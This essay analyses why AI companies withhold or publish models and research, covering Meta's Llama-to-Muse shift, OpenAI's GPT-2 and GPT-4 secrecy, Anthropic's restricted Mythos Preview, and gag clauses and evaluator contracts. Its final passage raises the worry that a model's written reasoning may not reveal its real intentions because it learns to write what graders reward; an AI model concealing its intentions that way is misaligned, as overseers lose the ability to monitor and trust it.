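In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights, with a 92-page technical report. The same day, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter that is still the company's fullest case for open weights.

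He argued that developers want a model they can adapt, run on their own machines and keep using, without a supplier raising the price or changing the rules. If many of them build on Llama, they will improve the tools around it and Meta will benefit, much as companies benefited from the free operating system Linux. Meta would also avoid depending on a competitor's AI the way its phone apps depend on Apple.

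Zuckerberg responded to the worry about misuse by arguing that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can inspect. He also argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large companies can use their greater computing power to stop people who misuse them. He thought that keeping models closed would mainly hold back American startups and universities, and would not keep the models from China, whose spies could steal weights that fit on a small drive.

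This argument is good for fraud or spam, where a defender can run more copies of the model than the attacker. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because extra computing power does not protect people from a disease once it is spreading. A release also gives the weights to everybody, while theft would give them to one government.

Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so releasing one cost it little revenue. Zuckerberg's commercial argument depended on this and on his expectation that competition would stay close, so that Meta would not give up a large lead with any single release. He had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta had not committed to releasing everything, and would hold a model back if its abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible.

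### The turn in 2025

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025 but no technical report. The model disappointed many users, and Digital Watch's *Meta pursues two AI paths with internal tension* mentions reports that Meta had tested it with customised benchmarks to make it look better. Digital Watch adds that Meta's leaders were frustrated that DeepSeek had used Llama to build more advanced tools, and that executives discussed switching to closed models from companies such as OpenAI. DeepSeek did build some smaller versions of R1 on Llama, but R1 itself was DeepSeek's own design.

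In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, its own first chief AI officer (Fortune, 2026). Wang took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July Zuckerberg published another letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, in which he promised to share the benefits of very advanced AI widely but also to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety concerns. Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that Meta might release less.

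Meta also tightened its rules for research papers. That autumn, Huang and Weinberg's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* cited two people who said FAIR's work now needed additional review before publication. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* attributes the story to six people and says LeCun considered stepping down in September, partly because Meta had named someone else chief scientist of the new unit. According to heise's *FAIR*, Meta wanted FAIR to work more on products and publish less, since other companies could also benefit from its papers. Meta denied that it had prevented researchers from publishing, which is consistent with the report of extra review, since a review can delay or discourage papers without blocking any.

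FAIR was already losing people and influence. In October Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, and former employees had said the laboratory was "dying a slow death", according to Fortune (2025). In November, SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025) reported that LeCun, who by then answered to Wang, was leaving to start his own company. A month later, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Zuckerberg was steering the company towards a model that customers would pay to use and that might be closed.

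### Muse, closed and then partly open

Meta launched that new generation with Muse Spark in April 2026 and kept the weights private. Users could try the model in Meta's products, and a few selected customers could connect their own software to it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Zuckerberg said at the time that the Muse family would later include open models, Ars Technica reported in *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

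Wang gave a safety reason in June. During development, the model had set off internal alerts about possible biological risks, and he said such risks were much harder to reduce after an open release than inside a Meta product. Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026) also quotes him admitting that Muse Spark was "not at the tier of the leading frontier models".

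Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a laptop. Meta made it by *distillation*, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed its standard Apache 2.0 licence, which has none of the special restrictions of the old Llama licences.

Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day. He warned against a few companies controlling advanced AI and asked Washington to help American open models compete with Chinese ones. He also defended distillation, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). In 2023, when Meta had the most popular open model, Llama 2's licence forbade developers to use its outputs to improve competing language models.

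He also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan described as Meta's most advanced model on the market. Meta kept the promise on 15 October with Muse Spark Open, which Arab 48 says is based on version 1.2. But three days earlier, Meta had announced two stronger models, Wonder and Wonder Full, and kept their weights closed, as AFP's *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reports.

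Wang cited security and performance as the reasons Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Zuckerberg had recently suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. The two positions are compatible, since Meta had announced Wonder and later sold access to it, but they differ greatly from Zuckerberg's 2024 letter.

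### Which explanation fits every turn?

| Decision | Leadership | Competitive position | Security | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama weights, 2023–24 | Zuckerberg, with LeCun as chief scientist | Behind OpenAI | Zuckerberg argued that openness was safer | Meta did not depend on selling access |
| "Careful" letter, July 2025 | Wang now in charge of AI | Llama 4 had disappointed | General concerns about future models | Move to a paid model reported by December |
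| Closed Muse Spark, April 2026 | Wang | Closer to the leaders, but still behind | Alerts about biological risk | Early access for selected customers |
| Open Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Wang | Chinese open models close to the leaders | Much smaller model | Paid access to larger Muse models |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Wang | Meta now had a stronger model | Extra safety training | Wonder remained closed |

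The change of leadership helps to explain why Meta turned away from openness in 2025. It can't explain the partial return, because Wang ran Meta's AI work in both April and October 2026, and Zuckerberg was chief executive throughout.

Security probably affected the decision about Muse Spark. According to Mint, Meta says that it gave the open version extra safety training and that the model passed the company's release criteria. If the training solved the problem, safety could explain why Meta kept the model closed in April and released an open version in October. To judge that, outsiders would need to know whether the new safeguards withstand the kind of cheap retraining that removed Llama 2's. But biological risk doesn't explain why Meta published no report on Llama 4, whose weights it had already released.

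Meta was behind when it released Llama's weights, and perhaps it did so because it had little to lose. But it was still behind in April 2026, when it kept Muse Spark closed, so being behind does not by itself explain when Meta opens its models.

The best explanation for which models Meta opens is how much it would lose by opening them. Opening Llama lost it little revenue. Muse Spark was its best model in April 2026, and Meta was preparing to charge for access. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes how Meta then priced version 1.1 below most rivals, which its advertising income allowed it to do. By November it was also selling a small model, Muse Ember, for $0.10 per million input tokens (pieces of words), according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026).

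Glimmer was too small to replace the larger models Meta sells. By October, keeping Spark 1.2 closed would have protected very little, because customers who needed Meta's best model had to pay for Wonder, and those who wanted free weights already had good Chinese alternatives. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding benchmark, against 85 for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

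Zuckerberg's August promise is the best evidence against this explanation, because he made it while Spark 1.2 was still Meta's most advanced model on the market. Meta may have needed the next two months for safety training, or it may have planned all along to launch Wonder first.

An explanation that fits five past decisions is easy to find, but this one also predicts that Meta will release Wonder's weights only once it has something better to sell. The explanation is wrong if Meta releases them while Wonder is still its best model.

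## Withholding research because it is dangerous: OpenAI and Anthropic

Meta cited biological risk as a reason for keeping Muse Spark closed, but Muse Spark was also its best model and Meta was preparing to charge for it. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much the decision was about safety and how much was commercial. They face the same difficulty with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both publicly cited safety as a reason for secrecy.

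*Safety secrecy* means withholding something to prevent harm, and *commercial secrecy* means withholding it to keep a lead. One act can serve both purposes. If a company keeps a powerful model's weights private, criminals can't strip out the safeguards and competitors can't sell copies. The company's managers may not know which reason was decisive, because they never had to choose between them.

The bare fact that a company withheld something therefore says little about why. An observer learns more from conduct that the two motives would make unequally likely. As an invented example, suppose the two motives seem equally likely at first, and a company with either one would keep the weights private. Seeing it do so leaves the odds at one to one. But if four in five safety-minded companies would brief the people who defend against misuse, and only one in five lead-protecting companies would,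 then seeing a briefing moves the odds to four to one. Three tests look for conduct of this sort:

- Does the company withhold the dangerous part or the profitable part? A company worried about misuse should hold back what an attacker needs, and have less objection to publishing facts that are useful only to competitors.
- Does it tell a regulator or defenders what it hides from the public? They can act on a warning, and telling them need not give away the lead.
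- Does it bear a cost, such as lost sales or a late product? Commercial secrecy should pay for itself.

A company can pass any of these tests for the wrong reason. It might brief officials because it wants government contracts, or accept lost sales because the publicity is worth more. Each test also applies only to a single decision, and the same company may keep one secret for safety and another for profit.

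### Bostrom's argument for sharing early and closing later

Bostrom asked in 2017 which kinds of openness would be good for the world, leaving aside what they would do for the company concerned. By "openness" he mostly meant releasing code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms. His argument for the near term has three premises:

1. Any number of people can use the same software or idea at once, so publishing spreads useful techniques at little cost.
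2. A single developer that decides to share more probably speeds up progress as well, especially if it shares theory. Bostrom was less sure about a rule that forced everyone to share, because companies might then invest less in research.
3. Faster progress in the near term probably does more good than harm, mainly through economic growth.

He concluded that almost any increase in openness is desirable in the near term. The argument changes for systems at or above human level. The developers of such a system would have to make it do what they intend, which he called the control problem, and society would have to ensure that whoever held it used it for the common good. His argument about this later stage runs as follows:

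1. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front.
2. The leader may need time at the end. Bostrom imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. Or the safe version might run a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.
3. In a close race, a leader that accepts the delay or the handicap loses its lead to somebody less careful.
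4. The more developers there are near the front, the likelier it is that one of them will go ahead without safeguards. If each had an independent 10% chance of being that reckless (my figure would be as good as anyone's), the chance that at least one is reckless would be 19% with two developers and 65% with ten.

5. Openness about science and code therefore raises the risk of catastrophe if it continues until very powerful AI is close.

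Bostrom also gave the benefits of openness their due. It makes it less likely that a small group will capture the gains from AI, which was one of Elon Musk's stated reasons for co-founding OpenAI. Outsiders can also correct a developer's optimism. Developers get constant feedback on whether a system works but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. His conclusions differ by kind of openness:

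| What the developer shares | In the near term | Close to very powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and code | Good | Risky, because it tightens the race |
| Safety techniques | Good | Good, unless they reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Good | Mixed: society can prepare, but the race may intensify |
| Goals and governance | Good | Good, because it builds trust |

A developer might gain the benefits of openness early and of secrecy later by starting open and then closing, since ideas published early would have spread by the critical time anyway. The drawback, as Bostrom saw, is that a developer that can close whenever it likes has not credibly committed to sharing anything. It would also build a long record of openness that ended just when an advance became important.

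The case for secrecy is weakest in assuming that a leading developer would use its lead to be cautious. Secrecy would let it pause, but it could use the same lead to make money. Bostrom himself warned that most groups will think themselves exceptionally altruistic and careful, whether or not they are, and could use that belief to rationalise keeping outsiders away. Safety researchers also disagreed about whether to be open. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people justifiably feared concentrating the power to create very advanced AI in a few hands.

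Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, considered more immediate dangers, such as automated hacking and propaganda. They asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings, as security experts withhold details of software flaws until the flaws are fixed. But they warned against using the risk of misuse to justify more secrecy than it requires, for instance "when the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness". They added that researchers who withheld results at the time usually did so because of intellectual property. They wanted anyone adopting new restrictions to give their reasons publicly, so that others could judge them.

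Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the report, worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. The report also suggested two arrangements that their employers later used: selling access to a model without releasing it, and sharing offensive security research only with trusted organisations. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established institutions to govern decisions about withholding research, because a company's stated reasons may not be enough to show that it isn't using the risk of misuse as an excuse.

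### OpenAI's early promises

OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015. In its founding announcement, which Fortune (2015) reprinted in part, OpenAI promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and to share any patents with the world. Encouraging researchers to publish is weaker than requiring it, but most readers would have taken the name and the announcement together as a promise of openness.

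About three weeks later, OpenAI's leaders were discussing when to stop sharing research. Someone had sent Musk an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander arguing that openly shared AI could help a reckless developer. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied on 2 January 2016 that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI and that it was fine not to share the science, to which Musk answered "Yup".

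OpenAI (2024) published this exchange after Musk sued the company for abandoning its mission. The text of its post ended the quotation before a parenthesis that VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* included. In it, Sutskever said that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". He had a commercial reason for openness at the start and a safety reason for secrecy later. OpenAI chose which emails to publish in its defence, but they are rare dated evidence of what its leaders believed. Anyone who in 2016 had predicted OpenAI's plans from its papers would have been wrong.

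OpenAI told the public part of this. On an early version of its "About" page, from when it had 60 full-time research staff, OpenAI wrote that it would "not keep information private for private benefit" but expected to create formal processes for keeping dangerous technologies private. In its 2018 charter, it said that it published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this, and sharing safety and policy research to become more important. Neither document allowed for secrecy to protect a lead, which gave OpenAI a reason to describe any later secrecy as a safety measure.

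### GPT-2

The forecast came true within a year. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 on 14 February. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. The company published a paper and a version about a twelfth of the size, but withheld the full model because it was concerned about "malicious applications". It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

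Many researchers objected to withholding the model. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton suggested that doing so was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post from the teaching group fast.ai, made a case for release and noted that OpenAI was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* supported withholding it, arguing that fake media had never been easier to generate or people more reliant on social media for the truth.

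OpenAI withheld the full model, which a propagandist would have needed, and the training data and code, which would have made copying the model easier. It had no product to protect, and it published the method in enough detail for two graduate students at Brown University to train and release a version of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. This supports Lipton's charge that withholding the model was futile, although the replication took six months and OpenAI had wanted time.

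OpenAI did share the larger models with researchers at four universities, who studied how convincing the text was, how extremists might use it and how to detect it. The extra time was less useful than it is in computer security, where developers can use it to patch software, because no patch can stop readers from being deceived. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. When OpenAI released that model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

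The cost to OpenAI is the least convincing part of the case for it, because it lost little or no revenue, received huge publicity, and created a for-profit arm to raise money a month after the announcement. Still, a company that only wanted publicity had little reason to organise nine months of staged releases and outside studies. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the fear "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to release systems step by step so that society could adapt. The fear could have been sincere even if it was mistaken, though releasing systems step by step also suits a company with products to sell.

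### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 and after

In 2020 OpenAI described its next model, GPT-3, in a long paper that gave its size and its mixture of training data, but it sold access instead of releasing the weights. OpenAI said that sales would pay for research, that small businesses could not run such a large model themselves, and that it could respond to misuse more easily this way. Brundage and colleagues had asked for this kind of candour about mixed motives.

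In its GPT-4 report of March 2023, OpenAI also withheld the method and the data, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected safety to become a more important reason because future models would make it easy to do great harm. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share so openly in the past.

OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 fails the test of what the company withheld, because the missing details were mainly useful to other developers. Someone who wanted the model's help with a crime needed access to it, which OpenAI sold, with safeguards. OpenAI's best defense is Bostrom's argument about the race, since publishing the details would also help people build strong models without safeguards. But that argument hardly justifies withholding the sources of the training data. Ben Schmidt of the data company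 Nomic AI complained that, without knowing the data, outsiders could not easily tell where the model was safe to use.

The company was more open about risks. It gave more than 50 experts early access to look for dangers and published much of what they found. It said only that it planned to share more of the withheld details with unnamed third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of disclosure.

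OpenAI also waited about seven months between finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it, and spent much of that time on safety work. Delaying the product was a real sacrifice. Leaving the method out of the report, by contrast, protected OpenAI's lead, though it lost the company some goodwill among researchers. The omission is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's early promise not to keep information private for private benefit.

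OpenAI continued to mix safety and competitive reasons for withholding information. It hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model from users at launch in September 2024, citing user experience, "competitive advantage" and a wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss, after retraining the larger one to test how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Two days later it launched the stronger GPT-5 and kept its weights private.

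### Anthropic's publication policy

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In March 2023, Anthropic said in its essay *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It did publish safety research. This policy is close to what Bostrom recommended for the late stage, but Anthropic adopted it from the start and so never built a record of sharing its main methods.

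Anthropic also disclosed in the essay that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began offering Claude in 2023, once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. In the meantime, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and won most of the public's attention. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first with a popular chatbot, which is much better evidence of a safety motive than not publishing a method. But nobody knew in mid-2022 how valuable that chance was, and Anthropic itself gave this account after the event.

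Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research. In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. The method makes models less harmful, but it also reduces the need for expensive human feedback, so Anthropic shared something valuable that competitors could use.

Its reasons for withholding the rest have changed, or at least expanded. In 2023 it wanted to avoid speeding up AI. By the 2025 transparency index, it was citing its competitive advantages. Both reasons may have been true all along, but only the first would persuade an outsider that the secrecy was for the public's benefit.

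### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave access to 11 named partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar models.

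Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times. Anthropic reported these flaws to the software's maintainers and described them publicly only after the maintainers had fixed them.

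For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can recover the document from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can check that it produces the same code. Anthropic can therefore prove later what it knew in April without helping attackers now. This is nearly pure safety secrecy, because it covers only the dangerous details and lasts only while they are dangerous.

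The model itself is a harder case because it was both the dangerous part and the profitable part. Anthropic was not selling it to the public, but still published a system card and a full table of results. It kept its training method private, as usual. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction on access "sounds necessary to me".

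Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview does best on telling defenders. Anthropic gave them access to the model itself, discussed its abilities with US officials and promised a public report within 90 days. However, Anthropic chose which defenders to include, and four of these partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, were also its investors. A company concerned only with safety would probably have chosen those four too, because so many people depend on their software, even though the choice looks like favouritism. Anthropic also let volunteers who maintain open-source software apply for access.

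The cost to Anthropic is hard to measure. It committed up to $100 million in free usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The $100 million overstates the sacrifice, because Anthropic values the credits at its own prices, not at what it costs to run the model. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time. Anthropic also gave up sales to everyone else, but if it was short of computing power, as R&D World suspected, it could not have served many more customers.

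Big Technology asked whether calling a model dangerous had become a way of advertising it. Anthropic's best answer is the list of repaired flaws, which the software's maintainers can confirm. The list doesn't address Khlaaf's separate objection that Anthropic gave no rate of false alarms.

Anthropic always meant its restriction on Mythos-level ability to be temporary. In April it said that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself, but wanted to offer models of its class widely once it had safeguards. It would first test these on a weaker Opus model. In October it introduced three levels of access to its models' strongest cyber abilities. Security professionals can apply for access.

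According to mythos.one, an unofficial site, the public got a model of this class on 9 June, about two months after the announcement. The site describes Claude Fable 5 as the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, except that it passes risky requests, reportedly those concerning hacking, biology and distillation, to the older Opus 4.8. Diverting biology questions protects the public, while diverting distillation attempts mainly protects Anthropic from competitors who want to copy its model. Anthropic could fairly reply that a copy might lack the safeguards.

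## Contracts and laws that decide who may speak

Employees and outside testers usually learn about a powerful model well before the public does. Their contracts mostly determine what they may say about it, though a few laws override those contracts. A *confidentiality agreement* forbids people to reveal a company's secrets, while a *non-disparagement agreement* forbids them to criticise the company, even if they use only public information.

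### What staff may say after they leave

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. They could not reveal that the agreement existed, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

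Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to act on the threat. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that July that the company had stopped doing so and would not enforce the existing terms.

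OpenAI's former staff were now free to call the company reckless, but their confidentiality agreements still barred them from describing an unreleased model. Outsiders could therefore hear their opinions but not most of the evidence behind them.

Soon afterwards, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter (Robson, 2024, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*). They wrote that AI companies held substantial private information about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked, but had only weak obligations to share it. They wanted companies to let former employees raise concerns about risk in public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law.

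Google DeepMind kept its restriction for another two years. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes a Washington Post investigation into British contracts that forbid staff to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. The clause became widely known on 21 October 2026, when research engineer Sofia Liguori told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's military work. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher who had also resigned, published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said he had formally complained about it in September and nothing had changed.

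Other British staff then found the clause in their own contracts. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, many had signed it as a condition of getting the job. On 30 October a Google executive told staff the company would not enforce it against people who leave. Google also said it had removed the part covering former employees from contracts for new hires. Existing contracts did not change, and NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that employees wanted Google to delete the clause from those too. Their request seems reasonable, since an executive's assurance is easier to reverse than a contract.

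British law already cancels part of the clause. Under section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, no agreement can stop a worker from making a *protected disclosure*. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to someone's health or safety, or one of a few similar failures. A researcher who reported that managers had ignored a dangerous test result would have a good case, but one who simply thought Google should not work with armies might not, since that work may be legal. The law also sets stricter conditions for disclosures to a newspaper than for those to the employer or a regulator.

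Few employees will want to test those limits in court. One told the Post that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Such a clause can deter people even if the company never sues anyone.

The clause has not stopped people at DeepMind from talking about the dangers of AI in general. Demis Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the chance of extinction was "not zero" and that it would be irresponsible not to talk about it. Bilal Chughtai, who left DeepMind in July, gave a similar warning, blaming a "manic race between AI companies" without singling out Google (Abraham and Kalia, 2026, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could kill all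 humans*).

Criticism of one's own employer is rarer and more informative. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly supported a colleague who had resigned in protest. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Some people took his post for a publicity stunt, but he wrote it while Anthropic employed him. A similar statement about Google would probably break the British clause.

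### Waiting periods and secrets between colleagues

A *non-compete* agreement stops someone who resigns from joining a competitor for a fixed time. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that DeepMind kept some senior researchers out of other jobs for a year on full pay, and others for several months. Google said its contracts were in line with the market and that it used non-competes selectively because the work was sensitive. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind employees contacted him "in despair" every week to ask how to escape. He was also trying to hire AI researchers, so he had his own reasons to object.

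A year of paid leave between jobs is long enough to protect most leads in AI. In the invented example from the section on why companies publish, rivals take six months on average to find an idea independently, so the chance that they still lack it after twelve months is e^(−12/6), or about 14%. After a year away, a researcher will therefore usually bring ideas that the new employer already has.

California doesn't enforce non-competes, and since 2024 its law has also covered those signed elsewhere. Britain allows them if they are reasonable. Google can therefore protect an idea more strictly in London than at its Californian headquarters, and some British researchers have considered moving to California to avoid their non-competes.

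Companies also keep secrets from their own staff. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had limited knowledge of its most sensitive projects to selected employees. While the company was developing o1, people on the team had to check that a colleague had clearance before discussing the model in a shared office. These restrictions protect against spies and careless talk, but they also reduce the number of people who could notice a problem and report it.

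### Google's review of sensitive papers in 2020

Google's publication rules of 2023 and 2025 mostly protected its products. A review it added in 2020 was meant more to protect its reputation. Reuters reported that December, from internal documents and interviews, that researchers had to consult Google's legal, policy and public relations teams before working on certain topics. These included face analysis, the classification of people by race or gender, the oil industry, China, and systems that recommend content, such as YouTube's. In at least three cases that year, managers asked researchers not to show Google's technology in a negative light. One manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems.

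The best-known dispute concerned a paper on the harms of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. She asked for an explanation and said she would otherwise discuss leaving. Google treated this as a resignation, while she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean told staff that the paper had left out relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient, and had reached reviewers only a day before the deadline.

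Dean's objections may have been sound, but conferences already have expert reviewers to judge whether a paper ignores relevant work. Gebru and her co-authors, who included the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, published the paper in March 2021, and it became one of the most cited in its field. Google couldn't suppress it because some of its authors worked elsewhere. If they had all been Google employees who wanted to keep their jobs, the public would probably never have read it.

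The paper contained nothing that would help a competitor build a language model. Google published freely about methods in 2020, including work on Transformers, so a reader who judged the company's openness by those papers would have missed its restriction on criticism.

### Apple before and after 2016

Apple went further with secrecy than any other large technology company. Scott Forstall, who led iPhone software development, testified in court in 2012 that he had recruited engineers from inside Apple but was not allowed to tell them what they would be making. The secrecy worked well for a phone, and most of the iPhone's design came as a surprise when Apple revealed it in January 2007.

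Apple's secrecy worked badly for AI research. The company did not let its researchers publish, and in October 2015 Bloomberg's Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, reported that this was making it harder to hire them. Richard Zemel of the University of Toronto said that Apple was completely out of the loop, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, expected it to fall behind unless it changed. An engineer who works on a secret phone can point to it once it is on sale, but a young scientist who publishes nothing for five years has little to show a university or another laboratory.

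In October 2016 Apple hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, to direct its AI research. Two months later he announced at a leading conference that Apple's researchers could publish. In their first paper, released that month, they explained how to make computer-generated pictures of eyes and hands look like photographs, so that developers could train image-recognition systems without paying people to label real ones. The paper won an award in 2017, the same year Apple started an online journal for its machine-learning research.

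Apple had almost unlimited money, but it had found that it couldn't pay researchers enough to make up for a publishing ban, or at least that doing so was too expensive. This fits Stern's finding that scientists accept lower pay for jobs that are more scientific. Lifting the ban did Apple little harm, since its new papers described useful techniques while its product plans stayed secret. Publishing didn't make Apple a leader in AI, so the ban can't have been its only handicap.

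Apple faced pressure in recruiting partly because Google and Facebook offered similar jobs with freedom to publish. By 2026 Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all restricted what their researchers could publish about their best models. A scientist who dislikes one company's rules now has fewer attractive alternatives, so a publishing ban probably hurts a company's recruiting less than it hurt Apple's in 2015.

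### What outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators need a company's permission to see its private models, and the company can set conditions. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". Both companies were planning for *embedded evaluators*, who work inside the company.

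However, Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the private talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have softened. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. They discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

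Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

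Anthropic's reply partly confirms the story, because a right to approve a report is a form of editorial control. Anthropic had chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and the two were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, it could block the first report by an embedded evaluator.

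OpenAI's arrangement is better for readers, provided evaluators really can mention the redactions. A reader who knows OpenAI removed a passage can ask what was in it or give the report less weight. If a company blocks an entire report, the public may never learn it exists.

Redaction can still remove the most important evidence, because the same facts often reveal both a company's methods and a model's risks. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's written reasoning reveals its real intentions. The answer depends partly on whether the company's graders rewarded or punished that reasoning during training, since the model might learn to write what they reward. Competitors would also want to know how the company used its graders, so the company could honestly call this a trade secret, but the evaluator's conclusion would be hard to check without it. A person with experience of such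 dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

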